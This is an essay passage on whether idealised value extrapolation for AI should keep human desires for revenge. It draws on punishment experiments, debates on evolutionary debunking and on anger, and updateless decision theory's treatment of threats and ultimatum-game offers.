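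### Starting from evolution

*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* (2025) proposes an alternative to CEV. It defines human values as the preferences about outcomes that humans evolved to have, including the compromises that let people live in cooperative societies. Its author thinks this definition would give AI systems a clearer target, because they could study those values scientifically.

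If the desire for revenge is an adaptation, as McCullough and colleagues believe, it would count as a human value from the start, regardless of whether a calmer person would want it. The definition also allows for values that depend on circumstances. In a reply to a critic, the author suggests that if people who grow up in a society that seems endangered consistently care more about social cohesion, this tendency could be part of human values. By the same reasoning, so could a tendency to become vengeful in places without police.

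But humans evolved as hunter-gatherers, and some of what they evolved to want is now bad for them. For example, people love sugar and fat, and then get diabetes and heart attacks. In cases like this, where there is no easy fix, the proposal falls back on something like CEV. The AI would discuss with people what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and so on, and were "more evolved".

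Someone therefore still has to decide whether vengefulness, like a taste for sugar, does harm in modern conditions. It might for a man in a city with good police, but not for a herder who has to protect himself. If the case is unclear, we again have to ask what the person would want on reflection, and whether he should hear about deterrence before or after he calms down. The main difference is that the evolutionary proposal keeps anger unless it does harm in modern conditions, whereas Yudkowsky's Fred only has to disown his hatred for it to be discarded.

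A critic objected that human values also include ambition, dominance and loyalty to one's own tribe, so an AI that copied them wouldn't be safe. The objection also applies to the desire for revenge, which protects the herder's sheep but led the Hatfields to burn down the McCoys' farmhouse. Knowing that this desire evolved isn't enough to work out how to keep the protection without the violence.

### Ruthless rulers

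In *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, Oliver Habryka (2026) argues that extrapolation can help even with people who seem very cruel. He imagines that Putin has everything he wants, no longer has to fight to stay in power, and can make himself smarter and wiser. Habryka thinks Putin would then probably choose a good future, and one far better than inhuman values would produce.

Habryka's main reason is that dictators commit many of their worst acts, such as crushing rivals and buying off cronies, to keep power. A ruler who could never lose power would have no need for them. He would still have friends, people he loved and a sense of beauty. If he hated a man called Bob, he might torture Bob forever, but Habryka thinks very few people would also create trillions of copies of Bob to torture.

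On this view, much of the ruler's cruelty is strategic, and he gives it up when it stops being useful. He can do so only because he has already won. The herder still has neighbours who might rob him. Habryka doesn't discuss cases like this, but his argument suggests that if the herder's temper is strategic too, and he understands what it is for, extrapolation would preserve it until he has some other protection.

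The commenter Thane Ruthenis replied that plenty of people enjoy having power over others for its own sake, and that many might still endorse cruelty after reflecting on it. For instance, a religious zealot might want some people to burn in hell because he thinks God wants it. He could lose his faith and still want it, because he had come to see a world with a hell as just. One reply was that cruelty could be part of ordinary human values and still reliably disappear on reflection. The experiments on calm and delay can't settle whether it does, because they cover a day at most.

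Another commenter suggested that hatred could steer the reflection itself. Someone who hates Bob may realise that giving up his hatred would make Bob suffer less, and so reflect in a way that locks the hatred in. Fred, by contrast, already hopes to be free of hatred before the AI works out what he would think with less of it. In both cases, the person's initial wishes could largely determine the result.

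Others doubted that Putin would reflect on his values at all, since he could make himself more intelligent without questioning what he wanted. One commenter on *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* guessed that about 1 per cent of people have more sadism than empathy when they are under no pressure, and that the figure might be 10 per cent among people who seek and gain power.

Yudkowsky has a fallback in case most people turn out to be what he calls "selfish bastards". The AI would first extrapolate everyone, then check whether the project's contributors, as extrapolated, would accept the result. If they rejected it, the AI would extrapolate everyone again, but leave out the parts of people that would not care about others' welfare if they had unchecked power. That would presumably exclude the part of a ruler that wants to torture Bob. It needn't exclude the herder's readiness to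 retaliate, because he may wish his neighbours well as long as they leave his sheep alone. But it could exclude the part of Fred that hates Steve, even if that hatred keeps his children safe.

Yudkowsky would also have the AI delete any worries the extrapolated people had about this check, so that the check didn't influence what they wanted. This would remove only one kind of strategic reason. If a designer went further and removed every strategic reason from people's wishes, the herder would forget why he had wanted his neighbours to fear him and would probably be glad to become gentler.

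## Whether revenge is an end or a strategy

If the herder wants revenge only to protect his sheep, he could become gentler and lose nothing as long as the sheep stayed safe, but if revenge matters to him for its own sake, he would lose something even if they were safe. Similarly, a man who keeps a dog only to frighten burglars can replace it with a good alarm, but if he loves the dog, the alarm won't make up for losing it.

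A person may want revenge as a strategy, for what it brings about, or as an end, even if nothing else comes of it. He may also want it as both. If he wants it only as a strategy, a better strategy can replace it. But if a procedure removes an end that he would have kept on reflection, he is worse off by his own standards, however safe he is afterwards.

Even if the desire for revenge evolved as a deterrent, a person can want revenge for its own sake. Hunger evolved because it kept people alive, yet most people who sit down to dinner just want to eat. To find out what avengers want, we have to look at when they punish and how much.

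### Desert or deterrence

A judge who only wanted to deter crime would care a lot about how often criminals get away with it. If a fraud brings in 1,000 dollars and the police catch every culprit, any fine above 1,000 dollars makes it unprofitable. If they catch one in ten, the fine has to be above 10,000 dollars. A judge who wanted to give criminals what they deserve would ignore those odds and base the punishment on how wrong the crime was.

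In *Why Do We Punish?* (2002), the psychologist Kevin Carlsmith (not the philosopher Joe Carlsmith), Darley and Robinson used this difference to study what ordinary people want from punishment. They had 336 Princeton students read about a crime and rate how severely to punish it, from 1 to 7. The average rating was 4.1 for less blameworthy crimes, such as embezzling from an employer, and 5.4 for more blameworthy ones, such as dumping toxic waste for profit. Making the crime harder to detect, or the sentence more widely publicised, changed the average by only about 0.1.

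In another study, with 329 students, the researchers asked 96 of them to sentence the same criminal twice more, once according to desert and once according to deterrence. The students' own sentences had averaged 3.8. Their average was 3.7 for desert and 4.8 for deterrence, and they gave higher sentences for deterrence whether or not the crime was hard to detect. The students seem to have understood deterrence as just punishing more.

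Another 351 students said they supported both desert and deterrence, rating them 5.4 and 4.7 out of 7. They also wanted a company to put more effort into preventing future embezzlement than into catching the embezzler. But when they sentenced him, only his blameworthiness affected the sentence overall. In *Incapacitation and Just Deserts as Motives for Punishment* (2000), the same researchers had found that a criminal's likelihood of reoffending didn't affect sentences either.

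Someone who believes in deterrence could reply that they would also punish serious crimes more, because those crimes are more important to prevent. The legal scholar Dan Kahan similarly argues in *The Theory of Value Dilemma* that we can't use economic theories of punishment to decide how much to spend on deterring a crime until we say how bad we think it is. Carlsmith and his co-authors answer that in one version of their study the crime was always embezzlement and only the motive varied. Students gave an average of 3.7 to a man who passed the money to underpaid factory workers and 4.5 to one who spent it on gambling debts and a lavish life.

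That answer isn't decisive, because people might also care less about preventing thefts that help poor workers. The students' indifference to detection is better evidence, since anyone trying to deter crime would presumably consider it. But they were sentencing strangers who had done nothing to them, which is different from taking revenge.

Molho, Twardawski and Fan (2022), in *What Motivates Direct and Indirect Punishment?*, used a more everyday situation, though still an imaginary one. They asked 308 people in Britain how they would respond to an offence at a social gathering. People were more willing to insult the offender or gossip about him when the offence was worse, but it made no difference whether the other guests were likely to find out how they had responded.

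### Punishing in secret

In *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014) ran a punishment experiment with real money. Each of 111 men could entrust 5 Swiss francs to a trustee. The experimenters multiplied the money, and the trustee could send back half of it, a quarter or nothing. The man then received another 5 francs and could spend any of it on punishment. Every 0.10 francs he spent took 0.20 francs from the trustee.

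In some rounds, the trustee would get a letter saying whether he had been punished, while in others he would have no way to find out, even from his final payment. Secret punishment couldn't teach him anything, but the men still spent more on it when he had kept everything than when he had been fair. They also spent more when he had made the decision himself than when a computer had made it for him, so they weren't just objecting to the amounts.

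The men punished more often, and spent more, when the trustee would find out. They may have wanted to deter him, or they may have wanted him to feel bad. Their own explanations did little to show which, and Kevin Carlsmith told Jaffe in *Why people punish* that "people don't seem to know why they punish." The men rated deterrence 3.06 out of 5 as a motive and retribution only 1.75, and those who gave retribution higher ratings were no more likely to punish in secret.

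Molnar, Chaudhry and Loewenstein (2020), in *It's Not about the Money. It's about Sending a Message!*, tried to find out what avengers want the other person to know. They had one participant give another at least 40 of 50 tedious tasks for the same pay. The overworked partner could then leave the first participant's 1-dollar bonus alone, cut it by 50 cents or cut it by 90 cents. Cutting it cost nothing. Only the 50-cent cut could come with a message, and the message varied between groups:

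| Message with the 50-cent cut | Share who chose that cut |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Your bonus has been reduced | 26% |
| It has been reduced because you were unfair | 41% |
| Your partner reduced it because you were unfair | 34% |

Most of the people who chose a punishment because it came with an explanation would otherwise have chosen the 90-cent cut. They gave up 40 cents' worth of punishment so the other person would learn the reason. Telling the other person about the loss without giving a reason had no significant effect, so Molnar and colleagues found little sign that people wanted suffering for its own sake. They also argue that a wish to improve the person's future behaviour can't explain the results.

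Some punishers may care more about equality than about the wrong done. In *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*, Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani (2026) gave 2,010 people in Britain and the United States six games in which another player might steal 20 pence. In one game, the theft left the thief with 70 pence and the victim with 50, and the victim could pay 10 pence to take 30 from the thief, leaving both with 40. In another, the thief had only 30 pence after stealing, so the same punishment left the thief with nothing and the victim with 40. A person who wanted revenge would punish both thieves, but a person who wanted equality would punish only the richer one.

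The most common strategy was never to punish anyone. Those who did punish fitted the egalitarian pattern better than the patterns that would suggest they were trying to change people's behaviour. Only 20 pence was at stake, so this tells us little about blood feuds, but it suggests that revenge can contain several ends. A procedure that removed all revenge might also remove a wish for equality, or for a wrongdoer to understand what he did, and a thoughtful person could easily want to keep either wish.

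### Calculation and emotion

Researchers also disagree about whether people take revenge out of calculation or emotion. In Carlsmith and colleagues' first study, the students' moral outrage and how serious they thought the crime was fully accounted for the effect of blameworthiness on sentences. This fits the theory described in *Testing the Intuitive Retributivism Dual Process Model* that a crime quickly produces a desire for retribution, and that aims such as deterrence have an influence only if slower thinking overrides that desire.

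In other studies, punishment looks more calculated. According to *The Demand for Punishment*, people who pay to punish free riders respond to changes in their income and in the price of punishing. In *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection*, 44 per cent of people whose partner betrayed their trust paid to punish him. They paid more if they believed that people around them had few chances to change partners. Someone who is stuck with a bad partner has more reason to try to reform him. But if the punishment was meant to reform partners, it failed, because punished partners returned less money later and were more likely to punish in turn.

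Krasnow (2016) found that people punish someone who mistreats others partly because they expect that person to mistreat them too. When they have direct information about how that person will treat them, they base their punishment on that instead. Krasnow concludes that the desire to punish evolved to defend a person's own interests.

None of this settles whether revenge is an end. People buy less wine when its price rises, even though they drink it for pleasure. A desire can also respond to useful information without the person thinking about why it is useful. Hunger grows with the time since the last meal, and anger might grow with the danger that the offender will strike again. The herder could therefore want revenge most when it would protect him best, and still want it for its own sake.

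### Can evolution discredit an end?

If revenge is an end for the herder, its origin might still give him a reason to doubt it. In Dale and Saad's thought experiment, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it.

In evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection plays the role of the pill. According to these arguments, some of our values are unjustified because they were shaped by natural selection, which doesn't track moral truth. Dale and Saad cite the philosopher Isaac Wiegman's attempt to debunk retribution in this way. If sound, his argument would count against the herder's belief that thieves deserve to suffer.

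The usual reply is that this argument proves too much. Parents who loved their children left more descendants, and people with a sense of fairness were better partners. If an evolutionary origin discredits revenge, it seems to discredit love and fairness too. Dale and Saad note that some philosophers reject debunking arguments because they spread to other beliefs in this way. Others try to limit which values the arguments undermine. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, for example, argue that evolution undermines selfish values but not impartial concern for everyone. That would leave revenge without support, but it might also undermine a father's special love for his own daughter.

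The reply still doesn't give revenge the same standing as love. Dale and Saad suggest that when an argument would overturn a large part of what we believe, it may be more reasonable to reject the argument. This is a stronger reason to keep love and fairness together than to keep revenge alone, since someone could stop believing in revenge without changing much else, but that difference doesn't show that revenge is a mistake.

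The argument also assumes that there is a moral truth that our values could fail to match. On some views, such as Sharon Street's constructivism, moral facts depend on people's attitudes, as the rules of etiquette do. Learning that table manners have a history doesn't make them incorrect. Value extrapolation also depends on people's attitudes, because it asks what they would want. Whether evolution caused the herder's desire therefore matters less than whether he would give it up if he learned that it had. People can keep a desire after learning its origin, as many parents do who know why evolution favoured love for children and love theirs just as much.

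A debunking argument can change someone's values even if it is unsound. Dale and Saad warn that an AI might change its values after encountering such an argument. An extrapolated herder could make the same mistake and lose something he cared about.

### Is the wish for payback irrational?

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum criticises revenge without relying on evolution. In *Anger and Forgiveness* (2016), she argues that ordinary anger includes a wish for the wrongdoer to suffer, and asks what good that would do. If the victim imagines that the suffering makes up for the injury, this is magical thinking, because hurting a murderer doesn't bring back the dead. If the victim feels that the injury has lowered his status, payback may raise it, but Nussbaum thinks he is wrong to care so much about status.

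Nussbaum thinks a reasonable person soon turns from payback to preventing further harm. Such a person can still feel outrage if it is directed at putting things right. She also accepts that anger has some use as a signal, a motive and a deterrent. On her view, an idealised herder would keep the outrage, drop the wish to hurt the thief, and punish only when punishment did some good.

However, people can want payback without the magical belief that it undoes the harm. The students whom Carlsmith and colleagues studied could think that an embezzler deserved prison without imagining that prison would return the money. The herder's status keeps thieves away from his sheep, so caring about it isn't vanity. Nussbaum's objection to caring about status would apply to him only if he still cared about it once he had some other protection.

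In *The Aptness of Anger* (2018), Amia Srinivasan argues that anger is apt when it fits a real wrong, and that it can be apt even if it makes things worse for the angry person. Bad consequences may be a reason to stay calm, but they don't show that there was nothing to be angry about. She thinks that people who have to choose between apt anger and their own interests suffer a further injustice. She also doubts that anger has to include a desire for revenge, since someone betrayed by a friend may mainly want the friend to recognise the wrong. This fits Molnar and colleagues' finding that people will accept a milder punishment if it comes with an explanation.

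On Srinivasan's view, an idealised person might become angrier, because he would know about more injustices. People can also learn what they value from their anger. Wallwork (2013), in *The Morality of Achilles*, imagines someone who thinks he no longer cares about being Jewish, until a friend's antisemitic remarks make him furious. If an idealisation procedure made him calmer before he heard them, he might never find out that he still cared.

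Nussbaum and Srinivasan disagree about anger, but neither would have an idealised person keep the desire for revenge that protects Jones's briefcase. Smith doesn't steal it because Jones would give up 300 dollars in earnings to see him in jail. If Jones only felt outrage, or only wanted Smith to admit that stealing was wrong, Smith could take the briefcase and put up with the complaint. Philosophical reflection could therefore leave Jones with apt anger but no deterrent, though this is an inference from their views and Frank's.

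### Fairness as part of the decision

So far, we have assumed that we can separate what a person wants from how he tries to get it. Decision theorists make the same division. A utility function ranks outcomes by how much a person wants them, and a decision theory specifies how he should choose, given that ranking. The post *Conceptual problems with utility functions* argues that fairness doesn't fit neatly into either.

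The argument starts from the ultimatum game. If two people are dividing 10 dollars, then under any split, neither can get more without the other getting less. The author thinks it is meaningless to ask which split two perfectly rational players would choose. Real people use their ideas of fairness to choose one. Adding fairness to their utility functions would change the game, just as adding guilt changes a prisoner's dilemma. The author concludes that human values are part of how people decide, so we can't simply attach them to an ideal decision-maker.

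Suppose two partners each believe they did more of the work and deserve 60 per cent of the profit. They might settle into a pattern in which they fail to agree a fifth of the time, losing the money, and each gets 40 per cent on average. Each partner's claim to 60 per cent looks like a value, while the willingness to lose money so that nobody gains by exaggerating his share looks like a strategy. But both are ideas about what one person may fairly take from another, and the author doubts that there is a principled way to separate the value from the strategy.

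The best reply, from commenters on the post, is that a selfish player would never care about fairness itself and would only imitate it to deter low offers. If someone does care about fairness, we can include it in his utility function. Another commenter added that an agent using updateless decision theory can sometimes get the benefits of valuing fairness just by thinking more broadly.

This reply suggests that we can tell the two apart by looking at cases without bargaining. Someone who cares about fairness will mind if one stranger cheats another in a distant country, but someone who is only being strategic won't. It is less clear that a responder can use strategy alone to choose the minimum he will accept. Proposers who know his minimum will offer it, whether it is 3 dollars or 5, so he should demand as much as he can get. But the proposer can reason the same way, and then they may both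 end up with nothing. If they both think half is fair, they can settle on that. If extrapolation removed the idea that half is fair because it looked strategic, the responder might no longer know how much to demand.

### Tests for a single commitment

Even if the line between an end and a strategy is sometimes blurred, we can ask how a particular desire for revenge would change if it stopped being useful. Suppose someone has stolen from the herder.

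| Change to the situation | If revenge is only a strategy | If revenge is an end |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, including the thief, will ever know about the revenge | He loses interest | He may still want it |
| The thief learns the reason, then dies, and nobody else hears of it | He loses interest | He still wants it, perhaps more than if it were secret |
| Police begin to protect his sheep just as well | He is glad to leave it to them | He feels that something is missing |
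| The thief breaks a leg by accident | He cares only if it prevents thefts | He is satisfied if he wanted suffering, but not if he wanted the thief to understand |

The most obvious test is whether someone would still take revenge in complete secrecy. This test is also the closest to the experiments, including those in which responders privately refused unfair offers. But it can give the wrong answer in both directions. A man who wants the thief to understand what he did gets little from secret revenge, even though he wants revenge as an end. A calm man who has resolved to punish every theft might do so even in secret, because exceptions would make his resolve less believable, even though he only wants to protect his sheep.

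The police test covers both cases. The calm man would drop his resolution once he no longer needed it, while the other man would still want the thief to answer for the theft. Public opinion on the death penalty shows a similar pattern in real people. Carlsmith and colleagues cite research in which supporters said they favoured it because it deters, but didn't change their minds when they learned that it doesn't. Kahan suggests that people often fit their beliefs about deterrence to what they already think is right. The herder might likewise say that he fights only to protect his flock, and still want to fight when the flock was safe. An AI would therefore have to predict what he would do in each case rather than rely on his explanation.

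Extrapolation shouldn't necessarily keep a desire just because it is an end. Fred's hatred of Steve may be an end in itself, and Fred may still want to be rid of it. For extrapolation to keep the herder's desire, he would also have to endorse it when he knew where it came from and what harm it did.

The answer could depend on the kind of wrong. The herder might happily let the police deal with sheep thieves and never think about them again. But if someone had murdered his brother, he might want the killer to know why he was being punished, even if the killer was already dying and nobody else would ever hear of the punishment.

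## How updateless decision theory makes the same threats without anger

If the herder wants revenge only to protect his sheep, a calm policy of punishing thieves could replace his temper only if a calm person would carry it out after the sheep were stolen. Under causal decision theory (CDT), he would not. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether a rational person would carry out such a policy, and updateless decision theory (UDT) is a more recent attempt to show that he would.

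### A ride out of the desert

The standard illustration is Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, which involves a promise instead of a threat. In the version in Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists*, you are dying of thirst in a desert when a driver pulls up who is completely selfish and very good at spotting lies. He offers to take you to town if you promise to pay him $1,000 on arrival.

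Once you are in town, paying would cost you 1,000 dollars and gain you nothing, because the driver has already rescued you. Under CDT you should therefore keep the money. The driver can see that you will, so he leaves you to die, but he rescues someone who would pay. If you value your life at 1,000,000 dollars, it is better to be someone who would pay even if the driver is right about only 51 per cent of people. Such a person loses 490,510 dollars on average, compared with 510,000 for someone who wouldn't pay.

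It is therefore worth being someone who pays, even though paying isn't worth it once you reach town. Jones's temper works the same way, since he benefits if thieves expect him to go to court but not from actually going.

### Useful dispositions and irrational acts

The philosopher David Gauthier thought that the usefulness of a disposition could make it rational to act on it. According to McClennen's *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (1988), Gauthier concluded in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that it can be rational to be disposed to follow a fair cooperative scheme instead of choosing whatever maximises one's own utility. Ross and Dumouchel thought Frank was relying on this constrained maximisation. By Gauthier's reasoning, the hitchhiker should pay because he is better off being the kind of person who does.

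Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, agrees that we should try to acquire such dispositions but denies that this makes it rational to act on them. He imagines two castaways who can read each other's intentions. One keeps threatening to set off a bomb unless the other obeys. To avoid becoming a slave, the second makes himself someone who ignores all threats. This is sensible because nobody gains by threatening such a person. Then, in a careless moment, the first threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. On Gauthier's early view, it is rational for the second to keep the coconut and die.

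Gauthier later made an exception for dispositions that turn out to have made a person's life worse. Parfit responded by changing the story. Suppose ignoring threats once saved the second castaway's life, so the disposition has done him more good than harm, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. It still seems crazy to keep the coconut.

Gauthier argued that people do better if they believe it is rational to act on useful dispositions. Parfit replied that a belief can be useful and false. A demon might reward everyone who believed that nobody acts rationally unless he is called Bertie and is wearing a pink bow tie, but the belief would still be false.

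David Lewis, in *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984), had taken a similar view of nuclear deterrence. Forming the intention to retaliate might be the best way to prevent an attack, but retaliating would only kill more people. Lewis thought it could then be right to form the intention and wrong to act on it. He saw no contradiction, because these are different acts done at different times.

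If Parfit and Lewis are right, an idealised herder would want thieves to fear him but would also see that punishing them was a mistake. To deter them, he would need something that reasoning couldn't switch off. In one of Parfit's examples, a man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that a robber has nothing to gain by threatening his children. Anger could protect the herder in a similar way. Neither philosopher was writing about value extrapolation, but their view suggests a reason for it to preserve his anger.

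In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) narrowed his earlier claim, holding that it is rational to carry out a costly commitment only if doing so leaves you better off than if you had never committed yourself. Keeping a promise usually passes this test, since the hitchhiker who pays is $1,000 poorer but alive. Carrying out a failed threat usually doesn't. Gauthier's example is a farmer who shares a lane with a neighbour and threatens to let it fall into disrepair if the neighbour stops helping to maintain it. If the neighbour stops anyway and the farmer carries out the threat, the farmer has no usable lane. If he had never made the threat, he would have maintained the lane alone and could still use it.

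A policy of making threats can still pass the test. Suppose ten thieves consider robbing Jones over the years, and five are deterred because they know he prosecutes. The other five cost him 300 dollars each, or 1,500 in total. Without the policy, all ten would have robbed him, at a total cost of 2,000 dollars. The policy saves him 500 dollars, so it is rational for him to go to court each time. But if he meets only one thief in his life, and that thief robs him, going to court leaves him 100 dollars worse off than if he had never had the policy, and he should drop it. Gauthier also ruled out what he called apocalyptic threats, which would do the threatener more harm if carried out than the whole policy could do him good. He admitted that this limited his own earlier defence of deterrence.

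### Choosing before the facts are in

Under UDT, it doesn't matter whether the threat has worked. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) credits the theory to Wei Dai, who proposed it in 2009. An agent who follows it chooses a policy instead of a single act. A policy specifies what to do in response to each thing the agent might observe, such as "if someone steals my briefcase, prosecute, and if nobody does, do nothing". The agent gives each policy π a score:

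*V*(π) = *P*(*w*₁) · *U*(*w*₁, π) + *P*(*w*₂) · *U*(*w*₂, π) + …

Here *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on are the worlds the agent might be in. *P*(*w*) is the probability the agent gave to world *w* before observing anything. *U*(*w*, π) is how well things go in that world for an agent with policy π, taking into account how other people behave if they predict the policy. The agent picks the policy with the highest score and then does what that policy prescribes for whatever has happened.

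"Updateless" means that the agent doesn't update his probabilities on what he observes. Someone who finds his briefcase missing would normally stop considering the worlds in which the thief stayed away. If Jones did that before scoring his policies, only worlds with a theft would be left, and in all of those, prosecuting costs him an extra 100 dollars. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) makes the general point that to act as you would ideally have committed yourself to act, you have to both choose a policy and leave your observations out of the calculation.

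*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) presents a later theory in the same family. An agent using CDT asks which of his physical acts would cause the best outcome, while an agent using functional decision theory asks which output of his decision procedure would. The answers can differ when someone else has worked out what the procedure will recommend. A thief who correctly predicts Jones has worked this out, so the output of Jones's procedure affects the thief's plans as well as Jones's conduct.

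A follower of causal decision theory in the desert would gladly bind himself to pay the driver, but he might have no way to do so, and binding oneself usually takes resources. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) points out that a follower of functional decision theory who faces an accurate predictor doesn't need to bind himself. He makes the choice he would have wanted to bind himself to, without using extra resources.

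### Jones without his temper

As before, a theft costs Jones 200 dollars and going to court costs him another 100. This time, let *q* be the chance that a would-be thief can predict what Jones will do. A thief who can predict it stays away if he expects Jones to prosecute. The others steal regardless.

| Jones's policy after a theft | Loss if the thief can predict it | Loss if the thief can't | Average loss when *q* = 0.5 | Average loss when *q* = 0.1 |
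|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecute | 0 | 300 | 150 | 270 |
| Let it pass | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

Under CDT, Jones decides after the theft. Prosecuting would bring his loss to 300 dollars and letting it go would leave it at 200, so he never prosecutes, however high *q* is. Under UDT, he compares 300(1 − *q*) with 200 and prosecutes if *q* is more than one third. His temper left him better off above the same threshold, because both calculations compare the thefts that retaliation prevents with the cost of punishing the rest.

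An owner who follows updateless decision theory prosecutes a thief even though he knows that prosecuting will achieve nothing. Any thief who could predict this would have stayed away, so the owner knows that this one couldn't. If he made an exception for thieves who couldn't predict him, it would cover every theft, and the thieves who can predict him would know that they could steal without being prosecuted.

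He therefore goes to court even if he only ever meets one thief, which Gauthier's test wouldn't allow. He might even carry out a threat that ruined him. If retaliating cost 100,000 dollars but 999 in 1,000 would-be thieves predicted it and were deterred, the policy would cost him about 100 dollars per would-be thief, compared with 200 for letting thefts pass. Under UDT he would adopt the policy and carry it out against the one thief who wasn't deterred.

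When few thieves can predict him, UDT gives better results than anger. If *q* is 0.1, an angry Jones still can't help going to court and loses 270 dollars on average, while an updateless Jones lets the theft pass and loses 200. An updateless herder could also punish thefts in his village but overlook them in the city, where he would lose 200 dollars per would-be thief instead of the 240 his temper cost him.

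Jones could also prosecute only some thefts. On the figures used earlier for Smith, a chance of prosecution just above 3 per cent is enough to deter him. Suppose Jones prosecutes one theft in 25, chosen at random. Thieves who can predict this stay away, and each theft by someone who can't costs Jones 204 dollars on average, instead of the 300 it would cost if he always prosecuted. The policy saves him money compared with never prosecuting if at least about 2 per cent of thieves can predict it. But they would have to predict an exact probability, and a thief who has watched Jones ignore 24 thefts may well conclude that he never prosecutes.

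These comparisons assume that thieves can predict a calm policy as easily as they can recognise a temper, which is doubtful because a temper, unlike a policy, shows in a man's face. Suppose thieves would recognise Jones's temper half the time but predict his policy only a fifth of the time. With the temper, he would lose 150 dollars per would-be thief. Without it, if he had to prosecute either every theft or none, he would be right to prosecute none, and he would lose 200 dollars per would-be thief.

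### Refusing low offers some of the time

In the ultimatum game, a responder also has to decide how much to insist on. Suppose he thinks an even split of $10 is fair. If he accepted every lower offer, a proposer who knew this would offer less, but if he rejected them all, he would get nothing from a proposer who honestly thought $4.99 was fair.

Arbital reports an informal suggestion by Yudkowsky for a responder who follows logical decision theory (LDT). He accepts any offer of 5 dollars or more, and he accepts a lower offer of *x* dollars with probability

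*p* = (5/(10 − *x*))^1.01.

Without the exponent, the probability of acceptance would be 5/(10 − *x*). The proposer keeps 10 − *x* dollars if the responder accepts, so he would earn 5 dollars on average from any offer up to an even split. The exponent lowers the probability slightly, so stingier offers earn him a little less.

| Offer | Chance that the responder accepts | Proposer's average take | Responder's average take |
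|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $4 | 83% | $4.98 | $3.32 |
| $3 | 71% | $4.97 | $2.13 |
| $2 | 62% | $4.96 | $1.24 |
| $1 | 55% | $4.95 | $0.55 |

The rule costs the responder money whenever he gets a low offer. When offered 4 dollars, he averages 3.32 dollars instead of the 4 he would get by always accepting. In return, proposers who know the rule have no reason to make low offers. The rule also wastes little money when two people disagree slightly about what is fair, because the responder still accepts 4 dollars about five times in six. Arbital gives no proof that two LDT agents would settle on this rule.

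Real people are more vengeful. Calvillo and Burgeno's students rejected offers of 2 or 3 dollars so often that a proposer who made one earned, on average, about as much as he had offered.

Rejecting low offers more often than the rule requires may be sensible if some responders are pushovers. Suppose most people accept 3 dollars out of 10 seven times in ten. This leaves the proposer with 4.90 dollars on average, so he does better to offer half. But suppose some people accept it nine times in ten, which leaves him with 6.30. If more than one responder in 14 is like that, and he can't tell which, he earns more than 5 dollars on average by offering everyone 3. The other responders would have to reject low offers more often to make up for the pushovers. This would explain why people are so harsh, but nobody has shown that it is the reason.

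People are also much more willing to accept 2 dollars if the rules stop the proposer from offering more. A responder who followed LDT would be more willing too, since rejecting the offer can't get a better one from a proposer who isn't allowed to make it. But anger at stinginess would have the same effect, so this doesn't show that people reason as LDT recommends.

A calm policy can also be greedier than an angry one. Arbital points out that an LDT responder facing a CDT proposer does best to reject any offer below 9 dollars, as long as the proposer knows he will reject it. The proposer prefers 1 dollar to nothing, so he offers 9. If extrapolation replaced the herder's anger with such a policy, he might go beyond defending his own sheep and demand some of his neighbours', unless his sense of fairness held him back.

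### Rational, or usefully irrational?

Economists often treat a readiness to refuse low offers as useful irrationality, which a rational person might want to have or at least be known for. Arbital rejects this description. The driver in the desert is looking after his own interests and would take anyone who was going to pay, whatever their reasons, so he isn't rewarding irrationality. Arbital argues that if people who follow one way of deciding reliably end up alive and richer, it is odd to call the other way rational.

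A second argument is that followers of CDT can be inconsistent. In the desert, one might pay 10 dollars to hire a gunman to force him to keep his promise, then pay another 10 dollars in town to send the gunman away. Economists usually count such reversals as signs of irrationality.

Gauthier makes a similar point using a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka. A rich man will give you a million dollars if, at midnight, you sincerely intend to drink a toxin the next morning, which will make you ill for a day. You get the money before the time comes to drink. If the only way to convince him were to spend the night tied to a couch with a tube of toxin in your mouth, it would be worth doing. Gauthier asks why you shouldn't just decide to drink it, which gets you the same million without the night on the couch.

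Parfit could accept that such people do better and still call their acts irrational. In his view, being rational can be a curse, and a theory of rationality isn't wrong just because people benefit from violating it. The two sides also disagree about what would happen if the hitchhiker didn't pay. To a follower of CDT, it seems obvious that he would still be in town. Arbital's answer is that a world in which he doesn't pay never exists, so there are no facts about it to get wrong, and he is free to imagine that he died in the desert in that world. This won't persuade anyone who thinks there are facts about what would have happened.

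Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* tries to avoid the dispute. The post discusses a version of a case by the philosopher Will MacAskill. You are the last person in the universe and must take one of two boxes. Taking the right-hand box will cover your living room in glitter. The left-hand box contains a visible bomb that will burn you to death if you take it. A predictor, now dead, put the bomb there because it expected you to take the right-hand box. It would have left that box empty if it had expected you to take the left-hand one. The predictor is wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases.

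Under functional decision theory, you should take the left-hand box even when you can see a glitter bomb in it, because people with that policy almost always find the box empty. MacAskill regards this recommendation as a decisive objection to the theory.

Schmied suggests that theories like UDT and functional decision theory belong to "commitment theory", which would study "how, precisely, we should force our future selves to be irrational", rather than to decision theory, which would study which choices are rational. On this reading, you commit now to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed yourself to. You then pay the driver because you made that commitment, and nobody has to claim that paying is rational. The recommendations stay the same, including the one about the bomb.

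This comes close to Parfit's position, though Schmied doesn't ultimately accept it and thinks that supporters of UDT are nearer the truth. A commenter on Schmied's post called Wei, presumably Wei Dai, objected that it gives up too much, and preferred to look for an account of rationality under which we should always do what is rational.

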